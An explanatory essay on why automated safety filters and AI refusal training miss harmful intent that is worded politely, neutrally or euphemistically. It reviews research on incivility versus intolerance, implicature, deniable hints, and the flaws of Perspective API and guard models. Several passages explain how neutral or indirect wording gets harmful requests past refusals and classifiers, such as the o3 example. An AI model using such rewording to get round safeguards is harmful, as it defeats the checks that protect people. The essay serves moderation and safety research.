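# Harmful intent in civil language: why safety filters miss it and what helps

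## Civil wording and harmful content as separate properties

Harmful intent in civil language is a harmful purpose expressed in polite, neutral, scholarly or euphemistic wording. It is a problem for websites that screen posts and for AI companies that screen user requests. Both rely on automatic filters, many of which react to hostile or alarming words. These filters can therefore pass harmful text that lacks such words and block harmless text that contains them.

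The way a message sounds can mislead readers about whether it is harmful. A comment under a news story might argue, without a single insult, that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which would strip a group of a basic right. Another commenter might swear at length about a late train and harm nobody. The same problem arises with messages to a chatbot. A user might greet the model, thank it in advance and ask for help in secretly reading a former partner's e-mail. A programmer might ask how to kill a child process, which sounds violent but is the ordinary phrase for stopping a program that another program has started.

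### Tone and content in political talk

The terms for the first contrast come from *Beyond Incivility* (Rossini, 2022), a study of political comments in Brazil. Incivility is a rude, vulgar or dismissive tone. Rossini's test for it is whether removing the swear word or insult makes the comment civil without changing its substance. Intolerance is content that attacks people's rights, equality or safety because of the group they belong to, in any tone. Rossini's example is the remark about welfare and voting, which would still be intolerant with any rude words removed. Intolerance includes hate speech, but also exclusionary claims that express no hatred. Some earlier research put profanity and racism on a single scale of incivility, so a high score could mean a lot of swearing or a lot of racism.

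Rossini tested whether uncivil wording and harmful content occur separately in practice, using comments on 157 political stories that Portal UOL, Brazil's largest online news portal, shared on Facebook between February and July 2015. Each story had comments on both Facebook and the news site that published it, so the topics were the same across platforms. Two coders labelled 12,330 of the 55,053 comments, judging tone and content separately. They found 37.8% of the comments uncivil and 7.8% intolerant. Of the intolerant comments, 48% were civil, and only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were intolerant.

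*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two labels to 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, a widely used test set for hate detection. The table gives an example of each combination of labels and its share of each sample. The shares for the comments follow from Rossini's percentages.

| | Tolerant content | Intolerant content |
|---|---|---|
| Civil tone | A polite objection to a new tax (comments 58%, memes 50%) | A calm case for taking the vote from people on welfare (comments 4%, memes 6%) |
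| Uncivil tone | Swearing about a late train (comments 34%, memes 13%) | A slur joined to a threat (comments 4%, memes 31%) |

All four cells contain examples, but the samples differ considerably. Among the Brazilian comments, rudeness was only weakly related to content. About 11% of uncivil comments were intolerant, compared with 6% of civil ones. Among the memes, the corresponding figures are 70% and 11%. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because Hateful Memes is a curated set in which more than a third of the items are hateful, whereas Rossini sampled ordinary threads.

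Incivility and intolerance also appeared in different conversations. Rossini reports this with odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) under two conditions. When a comment disagreed with others in the thread, its odds of being uncivil were 2.29 times as high. Uncivil comments had higher odds of giving reasons for an opinion (odds ratio 1.62), while intolerant comments had lower odds (0.80). Stories about minorities nearly tripled the odds of intolerance but had no reliable effect on incivility. These results suggest that a rude comment is often part of a real argument, and Rossini concludes that moderators should worry about substance before tone.

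Rossini's claim that intolerance surfaces in like-minded threads is weaker than the study's other conclusions, because the analysis found no reliable link between intolerance and disagreement in either direction (an odds ratio of 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.24). The sample also leaves out comments that the news sites' moderators had already deleted, which may be why the odds of intolerance were 1.42 times as high on Facebook as on the news sites. The study did not measure harm to readers, and the argument that intolerance does more damage than rudeness comes from democratic theory. Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, later designed an experiment in four countries to examine how people react to intolerance. They varied the tone of intolerant posts and hypothesized that people would judge the uncivil versions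 more harshly.

Vargiu and Garzia raise a more basic objection in *Incivility Does Not Exist*. They hold that incivility is a subjective perception that depends on context, not an intrinsic property of speech. Rossini agrees in part, calling incivility context-dependent. The objection makes the tone label less certain, but it hardly supports using tone as a stand-in for harm. Intolerance is also hard to label. The two expert annotators of the memes agreed on it 90% of the time, while a trained non-expert agreed with each of them less than 70% of the time.

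Researchers have since applied the distinction to training classifiers. *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills, Rossini and colleagues, 2022) labels 40,136 British and American tweets about immigration for four kinds of incivility and two kinds of intolerance. Most detectors learn one yes-or-no label, such as "hateful", and the team argues that a single label cannot separate speech that threatens rights from speech that is merely rude. Because intolerant tweets are scarce, the team used an existing toxicity classifier to over-sample likely candidates for about 60% of the dataset. This method will tend to favour rude intolerance and miss the calm kind.

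### Harmful posts and requests for harmful help

A post can be harmful in itself because it reaches readers and degrades or threatens the people it is about. With a request to an AI model, any harm comes later, from the answer and from what the person does with it.

Filters have to infer intent in both settings, because the words alone do not show what the writer means to do. Someone may repeat a slur to condemn it, or state a stereotype to mock people who believe it. Posts, however, usually offer some evidence of intent, because the text is complete and the surrounding thread often makes the point of a remark clear. Some posts also cause harm regardless of intent. The argument that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote attacks their rights even if its author considers it sound budgeting.

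A doctor and a poisoner can ask about the maximum dose of a medicine in the same words, so the wording of a request may not reveal its intent. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, notes that Claude typically cannot verify who it is speaking with. It asks Claude to weigh the probability of harm given the plausible reasons behind a request. A stated profession can make a borderline question more credible, but people also invent professions to get answers.

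*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this difficulty with 115 sets of requests. Each set presents one underlying task in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, where dual-use means that the request has both a legitimate and a harmful reading. Within a set, the apparent purpose changes while the task, level of detail and complexity stay the same. A model that reacted only to the topic would treat all three versions alike.

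Even so, the purpose in such a test is only what the wording conveys. A person who means harm has no reason to send the malicious version when the dual-use version asks for the same thing. A filter can only estimate the risk across everyone who might plausibly send those words, and for many dual-use requests most of those people are harmless.

### Four kinds of filter

Toxicity classifiers are the oldest of the four and come from comment moderation. They estimate how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The best known is Perspective API, a Google service. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the conversation, so tone is part of the definition. Separate scores cover insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and other attributes. According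 to documentation that a user quotes on GitHub, each score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. A toxicity score of 0.9 therefore means that readers would very probably call the comment toxic, not that it is severely toxic.

Refusal training changes the AI model itself instead of adding a separate program. Developers reward the model during training for answering acceptable requests and declining the others. The trained model then either answers or refuses, with no score that an operator could adjust. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, explains that this training is brittle when the user's intent is unclear because it teaches the model when to refuse but teaches it less about which answers are dangerous. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for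 the same technical details. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious. One pair cannot show how often this happens, but it is a clear example of the second contrast from the opening because only the wording differed.

Guard models are separate classifiers that label requests or answers safe or unsafe. Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) established the common design. The team took a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained it on labelled prompts and responses. The guard reads a written policy with numbered categories of harm, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. The probability it assigns to the first word of its output also serves as a score.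 The team judged comment-moderation tools inadequate for this job, partly because each tool enforced a fixed policy and none distinguished the risk in a user's question from the risk in an AI's reply. Current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). The operator chooses what happens after an unsafe verdict, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and additional review as options.

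An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a request for harm using a language model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the lists of numbers the model computes at every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes the request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds almost no cost because the model has already computed the activations, whereas using a second language model to check every conversation could double the cost. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A more recent probe scores the conversation token by token, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of an answer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages,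 compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

### How to measure a filter

A filter flags a text when its score exceeds a set threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a comment system whose default threshold was a Perspective score of 0.8. When a comment exceeded the threshold, the system warned the writer and gave them a chance to revise it. If the revised comment still exceeded the threshold, it went to a moderator.

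Suppose a developer tests a guard model on 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.5, the guard flags 80 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, is 2%. The developer then raises the threshold to 0.8, and the guard flags 60 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones. Recall falls to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%.

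If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the guard at its first setting, with a false-positive rate of 2%, will stop about 25 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Researchers therefore often set a limit on the false-positive rate first and report recall at that limit. Limits vary between studies, and recall figures measured at different limits are not comparable. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, while other evaluations allow 1%.

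Attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive an answer judged unsafe, describes the whole system. Suppose the model in the example, without a guard, refuses 85 of the 100 harmful requests and gives unsafe answers to the other 15, for an attack success rate of 15%. Adding the guard at the 0.5 threshold could lower the rate to zero, if the 80 requests it catches include all 15, or leave it at 15%, if all 15 are among the 20 it misses. The guard's recall is 80% in both cases. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) studies this overlap between the requests a guard catches and those the model already refuses.

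The same measures show how well a filter could work using tone alone. If a filter detected only incivility, but did so perfectly, using it to detect intolerance in Rossini's comments would give a recall of 52% and a false-positive rate of about 37%. On the memes, the figures would be 84% and 21%. Changing the threshold would not help on either set, because a calm intolerant text would get the same low score as a calm harmless one, and any threshold low enough to catch the first would also flag the second.

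## How indirect wording carries a hostile meaning

Someone who calmly argues that people on welfare should not vote states an intolerant claim outright. Other hostile remarks leave the reader to infer the claim from an innocent-looking sentence, so even a filter that looks for hostile claims as well as hostile words may find neither in the text.

### Implicature

The standard account of how people convey more than they say comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The reply suggests that the friend is dishonest, although it contains no insult and every statement in it may be true. Grice used the term implicature for a meaning that a speaker conveys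 without stating it.

The inference depends on what Grice called the cooperative principle. People in a conversation normally expect each other to be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. The hearer can then reason as follows:

1. Literal content: the friend has not been to prison.
2. Expectation of cooperation: this seems irrelevant to a question about his job, but nothing suggests that the speaker has stopped trying to answer it.
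3. Inferred meaning: the remark is relevant only if the speaker thinks the friend might be dishonest. The speaker knows that the hearer can work this out, and so implies it.

An omission can have the same effect. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader assumes that the teacher knows more than this and knows that more is wanted, and so concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. A filter would find no disparaging phrase in the letter because the damage comes from what the teacher left out.

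An implicature usually remains when the sentence is reworded. "He has stayed out of jail so far" would suggest the same thing about the friend, so a list of forbidden phrases would not help much. Implicatures are also often vague. Grice notes that the prison remark might instead mean that the friend's colleagues are treacherous. A speaker can later use this vagueness to deny the worse reading.

According to Grice, a hearer uses five things to work out an implicature: the usual meaning of the words, including whom or what they refer to; the cooperative principle; the context; background knowledge; and the assumption that speaker and hearer share all of these. A sentence read alone supplies the words but may not show who "he" refers to.

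### Politeness and indirect requests

In an indirect speech act, a speaker performs one act by way of another. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but people use it as a request. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker distinguish familiar formulas like this, whose literal meaning hearers rarely notice, from hints that a speaker could later disown. A gangster gives such a hint when he tells a shopkeeper that it would be a shame if something happened to the shop.

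Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory explains why people soften requests. Its central idea is face, the approval and autonomy that a person can claim in dealings with others. A request threatens the hearer's face because it makes a demand on them. The threat grows with the social distance between the two people, the hearer's power over the speaker and the size of the favour. Speakers can reduce it with friendliness, such as compliments, or with deference, such as apologies and hedges. They can also avoid making an open request.

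A speaker who softens a request treats the hearer differently but still wants the same thing. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee give the example of a guest who says it would be awesome if someone could pass the guacamole. Literally, the guest is only saying that this would be good. The hearer recognises the remark as a request and passes the bowl without being ordered to. Likewise, the courteous chatbot user who wants to read a former partner's e-mail is still asking for help with spying.

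Politeness theory treats hinting as the most polite strategy, suited to the requests that threaten face most. Lee and Pinker tested this with 114 people, who read short scenarios and chose the wording the speaker would be most likely to use. When an employee needed help with a difficult analysis, an open but apologetic request was the most popular choice in all eight versions of the scenario. Only 21% to 34% chose a hint, even when the favour was large and the hearer was a supervisor the speaker hardly knew. Hints were far more popular for a bribe (58%), a threat (86%) and a sexual proposition (91%).

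The percentages depend on which wordings were offered, but the pattern suggests that people use courtesy and indirectness for different purposes. People expected courtesy when a speaker was imposing on someone, and hints when the proposal itself might provoke a hostile reaction. Both are civil, but an apology or a thank-you gives a filter little reason to flag a message.

### Why a hint can beat both silence and an open offer

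Pinker and colleagues explain hinting as a strategy for speakers who do not know whether the hearer is friendly or hostile. Their main example is a driver who wants to bribe a police officer to avoid a ticket. A corrupt officer would take the money, but an honest one would arrest the driver for offering it.

This worked example uses numbers from one of Lee and Pinker's practice scenarios, in which half the officers are honest, a bribe costs $50, a ticket costs $350, and the penalty for attempted bribery is $500. The last column gives the driver's average cost.

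| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $350 | $350 | $350 |
| Offer a bribe openly | $50 | $500 | $275 |
| Hint at a bribe | $50 | $350 | $200 |

The hint costs the least on average because a corrupt officer accepts it and an honest one only writes the ticket. If q is the share of honest officers, the hint's average cost is 350q + 50(1 − q), compared with 500q + 50(1 − q) for the open offer. The open offer costs less than silence only if fewer than two-thirds of officers are honest. The hint costs less than either alternative as long as some officers are honest and some are corrupt.

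This result holds only if the honest officer needs more certainty before acting than the corrupt one. Lee and Pinker suppose that a corrupt officer will take the money when 80% sure that the driver is offering a bribe, while an honest officer will make an arrest only when 99% sure. The driver then needs a remark that leaves the officer between 80% and 99% sure. The honest officer may fully understand the remark but not make an arrest, because innocent drivers sometimes say similar things and a failed arrest has bad consequences. If both officers acted at the same level of certainty, the advantage would disappear, because any hint clear enough for the corrupt officer would also lead the honest one to make an arrest.

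Lee and Pinker checked this assumption in an experiment with 23 Harvard students. The students believed that honest officers were less likely to make an arrest over a hint than corrupt officers were to accept it. They also preferred vaguer wording when more officers were honest, as the model predicts. The sample was small, and the students only imagined offering bribes. Even when every officer was corrupt, the students tended to stay somewhat vague, which the money alone cannot explain. Lee and Pinker suggest that an open bribe is embarrassing as well as risky.

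The same reasoning applies to threats. A frightened shopkeeper understands the gangster's remark as a threat and pays, but one who goes to the police can report only that the gangster expressed concern.

A hostile post on a moderated website works in much the same way. Sympathetic readers can enjoy the remark if they are fairly sure what it means, but a moderator needs a stronger case for removing it because other people write similar sentences innocently. Automatic filters can also let such remarks through, since operators often set a high threshold to spare harmless posts. A filter may be even easier to get past than the honest officer, because it may not detect a hint that the officer would understand.

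### Insinuation and deniability

In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes how a speaker can make a hostile meaning clear but deniable. An insinuation, as she uses the term, pairs a harmless literal message with a risky unstated one. If someone objects to the unstated message, the speaker can claim to have been "just saying" the harmless one.

Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* adapts one of Camp's examples, in which a white estate agent is showing a Black couple homes in a wealthy suburb. The agent suggests that they might be more comfortable in a nearby, historically Black town, which the agent calls "transitional". When one of the couple asks whether this is because they are Black, the agent replies that their race has nothing to do with it.

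To understand the insinuation, the couple rely on unspoken assumptions about the town, the agent and what "comfortable" means when an agent says it to them. The agent can deny it by pretending that other assumptions applied, perhaps that the couple wanted a cheaper house. Camp argues that a skilled speaker makes the hostile reading the easiest to reach, so that the message gets through, and keeps the innocent one reasonable enough to fall back on. Tone, pauses and gestures help the speaker because they point to the hostile reading but are hard to reproduce in a later report of the conversation.

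An insinuation is also hard to answer. Saying "that's not true" would seem to dispute only the literal statement about the town. If the hearer spells out the hidden message, the speaker can reply that the hearer brought it up, but saying nothing lets the message stand. Camp suggests that the hearer can pretend not to understand and ask what the remark has to do with the conversation, or respond with another insinuation.

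Camp holds that a speaker is responsible for an unstated message if every reasonable interpretation of the remark includes it. Some other philosophers think that nobody can ever prove what a speaker insinuated. Elizabeth Fricker argues that what a speaker insinuated depends on private intentions, which the speaker can always lie about. Camp's standard is more useful for moderation because a moderator who knows the context can judge what a reasonable hearer would understand without knowing what the speaker intended.

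Like insinuations, dog whistles are deniable. They are expressions with an ordinary meaning for most hearers and a second, often hostile, meaning for some. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, argues that deniability helps to explain the spread of manipulative political speech.

### Why an implausible denial still works

Pinker and colleagues accept that many of these denials fool nobody, but argue that a denial need only be possible, not plausible. The shopkeeper knows that the gangster is making a threat, and the couple may find the estate agent's answer absurd. Still, people treat a direct statement as certain and even an obvious hint as slightly less than certain. A direct statement also keeps its meaning when someone repeats it to outsiders, such as a moderator reviewing a single reported comment, whereas a hint depends on its original setting.

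Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, asks how an officer can be almost sure that a driver's remark about paying a fine at the roadside is a bribe, yet have no proper basis for accusing the driver. Peet compares the problem to a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 bought tickets. Any given spectator is 99% likely to have sneaked in, but most people think it would be wrong to convict someone on that figure alone, because that person could be one of the 10. A few drivers naively believe that they can pay a fine at the roadside, and the officer cannot rule out that this driver is one of them, so the officer does not know that the remark was a bribe. Automatic filters act on probabilities, so this doubt does not protect a writer whose score is above the threshold. As a result, they also flag innocent people who wrote something similar.

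Berstler argues that hinting can protect speakers even when the hearer knows what they meant. Many groups expect courtesy in open conversation but tolerate hostility in hints, which keeps conflicts from escalating. Under such a norm, a person who responds openly to a hint seems to be the one breaking the rules. Berstler suggests that polite American society may treat bigoted hints this way, which would help explain why people who object to them are sometimes called aggressive. Berstler does not test this hypothesis about social norms.

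*Communication and deniability* (Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues, 2023) used everyday scenarios to test how people respond when a speaker denies an implied meaning. In one, Tommy tells his girlfriend that he "went to the laundry room", and she later learns that he was with another woman. In some versions, Tommy then denies having said that he was doing his laundry and explains that he was helping the woman use the washing machine. Such denials had no reliable effect on how much the 507 participants blamed the speaker. In a second experiment with 752 participants, however, denials made people more willing to accept the speaker's new account of what the words had meant, even when the speaker had a motive to mislead.

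A denial may therefore keep people from firmly concluding what a speaker meant, but they may still blame the speaker. This doubt could keep a post online if the rules require moderators to establish its meaning. However, the scenarios contained misleading answers rather than hostile remarks, and people may be less generous towards someone who has insulted them.

### Euphemism, technical vocabulary and academic distance

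Three other kinds of civil wording make a harmful claim harder to recognise, and the reader needs different knowledge to understand each one. The claim that people on welfare should lose the vote can illustrate all three.

A euphemism is a mild expression for something unpleasant. A writer might propose an electorate of "contributors", which sounds generous but is meant to exclude people on welfare. Grice's example is calling a man "a little intoxicated" when he had broken all the furniture. The reader has to know what the mild words refer to, and often the facts they play down. A classifier may have learned common euphemisms from its training data, but it cannot work out what a new or local one means from a sentence that gives no clue.

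When a hostile claim uses technical vocabulary, the literal meaning may contain the whole claim, leaving nothing to infer for a reader who knows the words. For example, "Disenfranchise benefit claimants" means that people on welfare should lose the vote. Specialist terms can still hide the meaning from people who don't know them. Grice describes two adults who speak obscurely in front of a child so that only the adults will understand, and a filter with a poor vocabulary is in the child's position. Better training can fix this problem when the filter is checking a post. It helps less with a request for assistance, where the filter may recognize every term and still be unable to tell whether the person asking is a doctor or someone planning a poisoning.

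A writer using academic distance presents a claim as a subject for discussion. "Some scholars have questioned whether welfare recipients should vote" reports a view without endorsing it. The sentence could come from a historian who goes on to criticise the idea or from a campaigner who wants to spread it. The reader usually has to read the surrounding text to see what the writer does with the claim.

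Detached wording can itself be a clue to a hostile meaning. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" that closely matched the score of a song. The reader wonders why the reviewer avoided the word "sang" and concludes that the performance was dreadful. This clue is much weaker in scholarly prose, where roundabout wording is normal.

A classifier built on a large language model can apply a great deal of general knowledge to a sentence, including the conventions of conversation that Grice described. It may well work out the prison remark from that knowledge alone. But it can't use general knowledge to work out what "contributors" meant three comments earlier, or how the next paragraph uses the scholars' question. For those cases it needs to see more of the conversation or document, because better training alone won't supply that context.

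## Why toxicity scores and human raters respond to rudeness

Perspective API scores one short text at a time, without the surrounding thread or any information about the writer, so the score depends mostly on the wording. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built it, trained it on comments that people could label toxic for rudeness alone.

### From definition to score

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and likely to drive someone away from a discussion. Swearing about a late train is rude but unlikely to drive anyone away, so it should not count as toxic. A calm argument that people on welfare should not vote could count, if readers found it unreasonable and people on welfare left because of it.

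The raters who labelled the training comments followed a looser rule. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotation scheme treated the two conditions as alternatives, so a rater could label a comment toxic because it was rude, even if nobody would leave over it. An early web page from Conversation AI, the research project behind the classifier, likewise says that the model compared a text with comments that people had called toxic or likely to make them leave.

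This helps explain why Perspective flags harmless swearing, but not why it misses calm hostility, since a polite comment could also earn the label by driving people away. A more likely reason is that raters can see rudeness in the words but have to imagine how readers will react to predict who will leave. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, raters also placed each comment on a single scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", so they had no way to record that a comment was polite but harmful.

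Averaging the raters' answers can further hide calm hostility. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, describe the usual method, which labels a text with the share of raters who call it toxic. Suppose ten people rate the argument about welfare and voting. Two have been on welfare and call it toxic, while the other eight see an ordinary political opinion, so the label is 0.2. If seven of the ten call the swearing about the train toxic because it is rude, its label is 0.7. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will rank the swearing as far more toxic than the argument.

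The second condition in Jigsaw's definition, that a comment is likely to make people leave, is also doubtful as a general rule. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Toxic comments drive some readers away and draw others in, so a rater's guess about whether people will leave depends on which readers the rater has in mind.

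Perspective's documentation presents the score as the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, or odds of 4 to 1. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1. The same score would mean odds of 4 to 19 there, or a chance of about 17%.

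Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input, so an essay that reached its hostile conclusion in the third paragraph would get a score based only on its introduction. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Test results from one version of Perspective therefore may not hold for another.

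The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Perspective's influence will last longer, because researchers have used its scores to label datasets, filter training text for language models and grade the finished models. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

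### Tests of what the scores measure

Piedras and colleagues built a test called SASS (Selected Adversarial SemanticS) to expose Perspective's weaknesses. It has 250 texts of one or two sentences, in ten categories of 25. Eight categories contain harmful remarks, including blackmail, stereotyping and sexual harassment, most of which use no hostile words. Another contains harmless remarks that a classifier might mistake for toxic ones, and the last contains neutral ones.

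A complaint about paying taxes to feed "lazy low-income families" scored 17.4% for toxicity, and a refusal to admit people of the reader's race to a forum scored 35.8%, but an excited remark that it was "freaking crazy" for someone to surf a 40-foot wave scored 67.2%.

The overall results use precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught about 9 of the 181 texts that counted as toxic, a recall of 5%. Its precision was 26% and its F1 was 0.08. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, reached a precision of 73%, a recall of 52% and an F1 of 0.61.

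These figures exaggerate the difference between the two systems. For 15 of the 25 texts in each harmful category, the team kept only remarks that Perspective had scored below 0.5. This guaranteed low Perspective scores on 120 of the 200 texts in those categories, but the team did not screen any texts against GPT-3. The human scores are averages of the three researchers' own blind ratings. Some of their choices are debatable. They include "You shouldn't think that way" as an example of gaslighting, but many readers would find it harmless without more context.

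The same team ran a fairer comparison on 1,000 randomly chosen tweets from an existing hate speech test. Perspective's F1 was 0.48 and GPT-3's was 0.52, so most of the gap on SASS probably came from how the team selected the texts.

SASS shows more clearly how Perspective treats swearing. Perspective flagged all 18 of the test's harmless remarks with swear words, such as one expressing delight at getting a job. These remarks made up more than half of the 34 texts it flagged in the test. Screening may have inflated this result too, but GPT-3 flagged 83% of the same remarks, and the team had not selected them to fool GPT-3.

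Perspective does not reliably detect rudeness either. For *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), Hede, Agarwal and colleagues collected 219 passages of about 200 words from three American news programmes. Two people rated each passage on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude and friendly to hostile. The raters found Fox News's *Hannity* the least civil, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* next and *PBS NewsHour* the most civil, but Perspective scored PBS as less civil than MSNBC. The team found that the uncivil passages from MSNBC were sarcastic and indirect. The human raters gave one of them 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, while Perspective gave it 0.12.

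Perspective did better on *Hannity*, where the rudeness was name-calling, as it often is in online comments. It also scored only one of the civil or borderline passages above 0.5. The classifier seems to respond to the kinds of rude wording common in its training data, and to miss both rudeness and intolerance when they are indirect.

Perspective also reacts to words that are not rude. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports that a sentence agreeing with a comment "as a Black woman" scored 32%, compared with 3% when the speaker was "a French man". Jigsaw had found the same problem in its early tests, where "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The company published the finding and tried to fix the problem, but Hede and colleagues still found raised scores for words such as "Black", "gay" and "Muslim".

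Identity words are a surface cue, meaning a word, phrase or style that often accompanies harm in training data but does not make a text harmful. People who write abusive comments often name the group they are attacking, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. Such a learned rule is called a shortcut. It works on text that resembles the training data and fails when the link between cue and harm changes, for example when the person naming the group belongs to it. A classifier can learn a similar shortcut from swear words.

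### How people judge civil hostility

Some of these errors may have begun with the people who supplied the labels. Bührer, Koban and Matthes (2025), in *Misreading uncivil and intolerant antiimmigration content in digital spheres*, surveyed 4,041 people in Austria, France, Hungary and Sweden. Participants rated uncivil anti-immigration content as not only more uncivil but also more intolerant than explicitly intolerant content. The pattern was similar in all four countries. Participants who had recently posted online hate were worse at recognising incivility and intolerance, and at telling the two types of content apart.

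Participants may have partly been inferring the writer's attitude from the tone, which is reasonable because someone who is rude about immigration may well be hostile to immigrants. But that inference cannot explain why they gave explicit intolerance lower ratings than rudeness. If the people who label training data judge posts the same way, even a classifier that copies them perfectly will learn to rank calmly worded intolerance below rude complaints.

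An earlier German experiment had the opposite result. Kümpel and Unkel (2023), in *Differential perceptions of and reactions to incivil and intolerant user comments*, showed altered comments to a nationally representative sample of 964 internet users. Some comments contained incivility (profanity or attacks on an argument), and others contained intolerance (offensive stereotypes or violent threats). Intolerant statements made people judge a comment as more offensive and more harmful to society, and made them more inclined to delete it. Uncivil statements did not have these effects. The researchers found the same result when they varied their analysis.

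The choice of comments may account for much of the disagreement. A violent threat is intolerant but not calm, and a rude attack on an argument gives readers little reason to suspect hostility towards a group. The German study therefore shows that people recognise open intolerance and do not mistake every swear word for it. It is weaker evidence that they recognise intolerance in civil language, meaning polite, neutral, scholarly or euphemistic wording.

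People may also recognise the difference between rudeness and intolerance without acting on it. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) showed 5,130 Americans posts about gay people, billionaires or a Christian truck driver. Participants chose whether "civil", "uncivil", "intolerant" or "threatening" best described each post, and the most common choice matched the type of post the researchers had written. Some participants saw a civil post that opposed the group, such as a complaint that Hollywood should stop promoting stories about gay couples. They most often described it as "intolerant" or "civil", so many noticed hostility in polite wording.

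When the researchers asked what the platform should do, incivility and intolerance had nearly the same effect. Compared with the civil post, incivility raised support for some kind of action by 19.3 percentage points and intolerance by 19.2, while a threat to punch someone raised it by 41.9. Asking raters whether a post should come down, or whether it is toxic, may therefore produce the same answer for incivility and intolerance. Asking separately about tone and content lets raters report which problem they noticed.

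Civil wording may also make other users less likely to help the target. *Too civil to care* (Obermaier, Schmid and Rieger, 2023) found that participants considered homophobic hate speech less uncivil than hate speech against women. Participants felt more responsible and more willing to confront the author when the posts attacked women. The experiment varied the group under attack, not the tone of a fixed message, so it gives only indirect evidence about politeness.

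The planned experiment by Rossini and colleagues would test the effect of politeness directly. About 2,000 people in each of Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States would see mock social media posts that vary in target (women or LGBT people), tone (civil or uncivil) and type of intolerance (discriminatory, hateful or threatening). These twelve combinations would let the researchers compare civil and uncivil versions of the same kind of attack. The researchers would ask participants how harmful the post is, how they would react to it and whether platforms should moderate such content. The team does not appear to have published any results.

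Some researchers want to measure readers' reactions more closely instead of changing the labels. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) defines toxicity as a relation between a message, its context and a particular audience. A message is toxic to the extent that the audience sees it as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result. An insult in Chinese would be toxic to a recipient who understands it but not to one who knows no Chinese.

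This definition accounts well for cases where the same words hurt one group and amuse another. It also makes the result depend on whose reactions are measured. If most readers do not notice that a polite post is intolerant, a measure of their reactions will be low for the same reason their toxicity ratings are. The measure would detect the post only if it gave separate weight to the people whose rights the post attacks.

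### Separate labels for tone and content

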